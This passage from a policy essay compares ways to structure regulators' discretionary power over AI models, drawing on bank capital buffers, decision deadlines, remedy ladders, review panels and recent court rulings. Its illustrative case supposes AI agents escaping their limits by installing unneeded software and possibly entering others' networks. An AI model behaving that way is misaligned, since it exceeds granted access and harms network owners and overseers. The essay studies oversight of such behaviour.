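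The committee therefore expects officials to also look at other evidence, such as asset prices and banks' funding costs, and to decide on the buffer at least every quarter. They may set a buffer different from the formula's figure if they explain the choice publicly. Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

### Why most countries left the buffer at zero

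Officials rarely used this power at first. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Different Approaches to Implementing a Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2020) reports that three-quarters of the committee's 28 member jurisdictions had never raised the buffer above zero before the Covid-19 pandemic. *The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020) covers a different group of 33 mostly European economies, 15 of which had announced a positive buffer by the end of 2019. Officials had based their decisions more on judgement than on the formula.

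Lagaria (2021), in *Releasable and Non-Releasable Capital Buffers in the European Union*, describes a "general inaction bias" among EU countries before the pandemic, although a zero buffer was not always a mistake, since the formula also gives zero when credit is weak. One worry was that a higher buffer would do the economy more harm than good. Couaillier, Idier and Scalone, economists at the French central bank, replied in 2019 that countries that had raised the buffer had seen no negative effects, although none had yet been through a full financial cycle with it in place.

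The duty to explain put little pressure on officials. The committee lets them give the formula little weight, and it expects them to comment publicly only once a year unless they change the buffer or their outlook shifts. When the formula gives zero, officials who do nothing are following it, so they have no departure to explain.

At least 17 jurisdictions have since adopted, or are adopting, a countercyclical capital buffer that stays above zero in normal times, with targets from 0.5% to 2%, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Range of practices in implementing a positive neutral countercyclical capital buffer* (2024). Regulators there accept that they may not spot a growing risk in time, and that a shock such as a pandemic may have nothing to do with credit. In 2020, only countries that already had a buffer could cut it. A standing buffer also means officials don't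 have to raise it from zero, which investors might read as a warning of a crisis. Officials can still raise the buffer further when they see a reason. The Czech National Bank, whose normal rate is 1%, has announced a rate of 1.5% from July 2027, citing strong lending and rising debt and house prices, as Jyotsna V reports in *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate*.

An AI regulator could borrow the idea of a standing buffer by requiring some precautions at all times, such as making every developer keep detailed logs and an earlier version of its agents ready for use. Officials would then not have to declare a danger before those precautions were in place. The formula is harder to borrow, because the committee tested its thresholds against decades of banking crises in many countries, and nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters. A count of escapes may be good enough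 to decide when officials must review the risk, but it is a poor basis for deciding how strict they should be.

### Making officials decide

A law can require officials to make a decision when a signal appears without dictating what they decide. If reported escapes doubled in a quarter, for example, the office would have ten days to choose a response, and "no action" would be a permitted choice. The number that triggers this duty can be crude, because a false alarm takes up only some staff time.

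US transport law treats advice from crash investigators similarly. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a safety recommendation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Authorities carry out most of the board's recommendations, although they might carry out many of them even without a deadline.

An overloaded office can meet every deadline by deciding not to act. Developers can also withhold a few reports to keep the total from doubling, so staff should be able to start the decision period without that trigger.

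Officials who must publish their reasons for not acting will find it harder to defend a decision made without good ones. The Bank of Greece left its buffer at 0.5% for the second quarter of 2026 and explained why. According to the news site To Manifesto, the bank saw early signs of risk in business lending and house prices, but no excessive growth in credit overall. If Greek property prices crash, people can use that statement to judge whether the decision was reasonable. Officials kept no record of key meetings about Davis-Besse, so nobody could review their reasoning in the same way.

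Officials who must give reasons may fall back on stock phrases about continuing to monitor the situation. A law could require them to state what evidence would change their minds, so that the next official can check for it. Publishing their reasons can also hurt a company that turns out to be blameless, so the office may have to leave out names at first.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Under a rebuttable presumption, officials treat a published indicator as decisive unless the company shows otherwise. For example, a developer above the EU's compute threshold can present evidence that its model poses no systemic risk. This approach suits an office with little data of its own, because the developer holds the logs and has a reason to produce them to rebut the presumption.

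A presumption can be unfair if it requires a company to prove that its agents will never cause harm, which no company can do. A presumption is therefore better suited to ordering tests of the agents than to suspending them. It also does not trigger action by itself. The downgrade of Silicon Valley Bank created a presumption of enforcement action, but the bank failed before regulators took any. An AI law would need to set a date on which testing begins unless the company has rebutted the presumption.

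### A ladder of remedies

An official whose only tool is a shutdown may be too slow to use it, or may use it for a problem that needed a patch. A ladder gives her a response for each level of evidence:

1. Questions that the developer must answer, if there is a reasonable suspicion.
2. Tests by an independent laboratory, if the answers leave the suspicion standing.
3. Conditions, such as a repair or closer monitoring, if the tests find a weakness.
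4. Partial limits on one function, group of users or setting, if the weakness could cause serious harm before the developer repairs it.
5. Suspension, if smaller measures would leave too much of the danger in place.

The EU's AI Act has a similar sequence, and California's newer rules for driverless cars allow partial limits.

Officials may never move beyond the mildest steps, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse. Each step therefore needs a deadline by which the office escalates, eases off or closes the case. Officials must also be free to skip steps, because a questionnaire would not stop an AI agent that is already attacking a power grid.

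### Orders that lapse and reviewers who can overturn them

If an order lapses on a fixed date, officials have to justify it again to keep it. The weakness of automatic expiry is that an order can lapse while the risk remains. Because of the six-month limit on its emergency standards, OSHA withdrew most of its Covid-19 standard for health care before the pandemic had ended. A developer can also try to outlast an order by answering slowly, so the period should pause while the developer withholds data.

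Review works best when it doesn't depend on the company asking for it. Under US foreign intelligence law, the Attorney General can approve emergency surveillance without a court order, but must apply to a special court within seven days, and the surveillance must stop if the court refuses. An AI law could likewise let officials issue an order immediately, then require them to defend it before an independent panel within a week. Automatic review would have produced a ruling on the June export order, which ended without one.

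Judges may know little about AI, though, and they often defer to officials who cite national security, as the D.C. Circuit did over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The surveillance court usually hears only from the government. A panel for AI orders would need its own technical experts and would have to hear from the developer.

### A decision-maker whom the president can dismiss

The person who decides became harder to protect from political pressure on 29 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (Supreme Court of the United States, 2026), six of the nine justices held that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, without giving a cause. Congress had allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office",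 and President Trump had fired the commission's two Democrats without alleging any of these. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the firings as part of a broader campaign to replace the leaders of independent agencies with loyalists.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must answer to him. It overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from being dismissed at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. An office that could suspend an AI model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so a president could fire its head for restricting a favoured company or for refusing to restrict one he disliked.

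The Federal Reserve is an exception that a new AI office could hardly copy. On the same day, the Court ruled for a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls that ruling narrow because it rested on the government's failure to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads it more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI office would lack.

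Congress can still control how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate approval of appointees, minimum attendance and supermajority votes among the options. On a five-member board with three members from the president's party, a four-vote requirement would mean that every suspension needed at least one minority vote. But if the law defined the supermajority as a share of serving members, a president could avoid this check by dismissing the minority members and leaving their seats empty. If the law defined it as a share of all five seats, the board could not suspend anything while those seats were empty.

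Congress could also separate the people who test a model from those who restrict it. The Court left open the possibility that some offices have no executive power, so a laboratory that only tests models and publishes results might keep some protection. A president could still order or block a restriction, but everyone could see whether the test results supported that decision. The ruling concerns federal officials, so it does not decide how a state may protect its own officials.

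### Three ways the power can fail

Officials may never use a discretionary power, use it arbitrarily, or use it the way a competitor or the industry wants. Most measures against these failures work better for one than for the others, and some make another worse.

| Device | Never used | Used arbitrarily | Steered by a competitor or the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | Helps, unless "no action" becomes routine | Little effect | Makes lobbying for delay harder |
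| Published reasons for inaction | Helps | Lets outsiders compare cases | Can reveal reliance on a company's claims |
| Rebuttable presumption | Helps if it takes effect on a set date | Helps if the indicator is public | Companies may lobby over the indicator |
| Ladder of remedies | Makes the first steps easier | Limits the harm from a mistake | Companies may offer small concessions to avoid more |
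| Automatic expiry | May end an order too soon | Helps | Companies may try to outlast the order |
| Independent review | May make officials more cautious | Helps | Helps if reviewers can test claims themselves |
| Protected decision-maker | Helps against political pressure not to act | Helps against political orders | Little effect |

Officials need a separate safeguard against being steered by a company's competitors. Rozenshtein points out that Amazon, the source of the June warning, invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. Amazon also develops its own AI models, so it had reasons both to protect Anthropic and to want it held back. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted in bad faith, and a competitor may be better than anyone else at finding a flaw.

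Officials can use such a tip as a reason to test the model. They should record who sent it and what the sender stands to gain, then run the same test on rival models, including the sender's. If several models fail, an order against one company mostly shifts the danger to its rivals' models. Anthropic said several models would have failed such a test in June.

A whole industry's influence on officials is harder to notice because it often leads them not to act. Publishing reasons for their decisions helps only if officials have their own evidence, which nuclear regulators partly lacked at Davis-Besse.

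### Proposals since June

The export order led to several proposals for a better process. The most complete is Rasser's (2026) *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. He wants Congress to create a security review agency around CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. The agency would normally review models for 30 days before release. If a credible and acute threat appeared, it could issue a temporary order after a 72-hour review. Independent experts would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof, and orders would lapse if officials missed a deadline. A narrow jailbreak might lead only to a patch and monitoring.

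Critics warn that companies would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to capture, because one company's unverified claim can determine what happens to another company. That is a fair point about June, but his agency's independence would rest partly on fixed terms for its leaders, which probably would not stop a president from dismissing them after *Trump v. Slaughter*. His other safeguards, protected funding and mandatory written findings, do not depend on job security.

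A proposal from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, divides the work between existing agencies. CAISI would examine models, and BIS, the export control agency, could restrict a model only after CAISI issued a written finding. The government would publish its criteria, including how it distinguishes a bug that a patch can fix from a national emergency. Officials would notify Congress of an emergency order within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless they renewed it on new evidence.

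The Atlantic Council's proposal would also require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before officials suspended public access to a model. This would prevent them from acting on a signal such as forty escapes that hurt nobody, even if the escapes showed that a disaster was likely. The proposal is more useful in warning that companies may stop sharing test results with CAISI if the results can lead to enforcement. The threshold for a review should therefore not depend on what companies volunteer.

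*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a time limit for pre-release reviews, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, ranging from release to restriction, and give written reasons that the developer could appeal. If the reviewing body failed to report on its work, it would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Release by default prevents endless delay, but it is risky when the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because reviewers may run out of time and nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

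In an essay published days before the June order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the government to be able to block a model that it finds, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks" (quoted by Rozenshtein). He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei's company has a lot to gain from such protection, and it could afford an expensive assessment more easily than a small rival. His proposal also depends on who chooses and pays the assessors, because an assessor that relies on developers for work has a reason to please them.

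### The case against any such power

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an agency with the power to decide when a model is safe enough is likely to become politicised and captured by industry. It considers retaliation a particular risk because a government could punish a company for the expressive content its models produce.

Procedural safeguards only partly restrain discretion. An official can decide first and write the required findings afterwards, as critics say Defense Secretary Hegseth did with Anthropic. A lawful, routine procedure might also lead officials to restrict models more often, since they would no longer have to stretch an old statute to do so.

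But the Cato Institute considers the current informal system worse in some ways than formal licensing, because companies cannot see the standard or effectively dispute the result. It wants Congress to pass a law that allows officials to act only on significant risks and subjects them to oversight. Refusing to create a new power would leave officials with their existing ones, including the export controls they used in June.

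Creating a new power would not remove the old ones. Unless Congress also limits those, companies would face one more power, and its safeguards would apply only when officials chose to use it.

### Forty escapes, day by day

Suppose a law gives the office in the invented case the ladder, the deadlines and an independent review panel. If reported escapes double in a quarter, a ten-day deadline begins. All figures are illustrative.

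| Day | Who decides | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody, because the clock starts automatically | The office must choose a response by day 10 | Forty reports, up from twenty |
| 1 | A case officer | Every developer must answer questions by day 8 | The doubling |
| 10 | The head of the office | A laboratory will test one company's agents, with no restriction yet | That company's escape rate has quadrupled |
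| 17 | The head of the office | The agents may not install software for 30 days | The laboratory's results |
| 24 | The independent panel | The order stands, with one exemption | The results, the company's logs and both sides' arguments |
| 40 | The head of the office | The order ends | The repaired agents pass the same test |

The developers' answers show that one company accounts for the whole increase in escapes. Its escapes rose from 5 in 2 million agent runs to 25 in 2.5 million, or from 2.5 to 10 per million. The other companies' combined total stayed at 15 while their runs rose from 8 million to 10 million. The company had not changed how it looks for escapes, so better monitoring does not explain its increase. Meanwhile, a rival writes to the office demanding a ban. The case officer records the letter and adds the rival's agents to the test.

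On day 10, the head of the office still thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and, if it is, a 2% chance that it will strike within a month. A 30-day suspension would cost $200 million and avert half of a $100 billion loss. Its expected saving is 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $100 million, which is less than its cost, so it isn't worth imposing. She orders the test and publishes her reasons without naming the company. If she had decided to take no action, she would also have had to publish her reasons, along with the evidence that would change her mind.

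On day 17, the laboratory reports that the company's agents escape by installing software they don't need, and that the rival's agents do not. This positive test raises the chance that the danger is real to about 47%, as in the earlier calculation. A suspension would now save an expected $470 million or so, well above its cost. But a ban on installing software would cost only $30 million and avert 48% of the loss instead of 50%, saving an expected $450 million or so. Because a suspension would save only about $19 million more and cost an extra $170 million, she chooses the ban.

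The limit takes effect immediately. Delaying it by a week for a hearing would add about $105 million in expected harm and save the company at most $7 million.

The panel, whose members do not report to her, hears both sides on day 24. The company shows that two of its reports described the same escape, but correcting the count barely changes the rate. It also shows that hospitals need one kind of security update that the agents install. The panel exempts those updates and upholds the rest of the order, which the company can still challenge in court.

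The company then says it has repaired the agents. The head of the office waits for the laboratory to repeat its test. The agents pass, and she lifts the order on day 40, a week before it would have lapsed. If they had failed again, she could have used that result as new evidence to renew the order. If they had bypassed the limit and entered someone else's network, she could have suspended them that day, with another hearing within a week.

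The president could also have dismissed her on day 18 because the company was a political ally. Her successor could have lifted the order that afternoon, but the laboratory's results and her reasons would already have been public.
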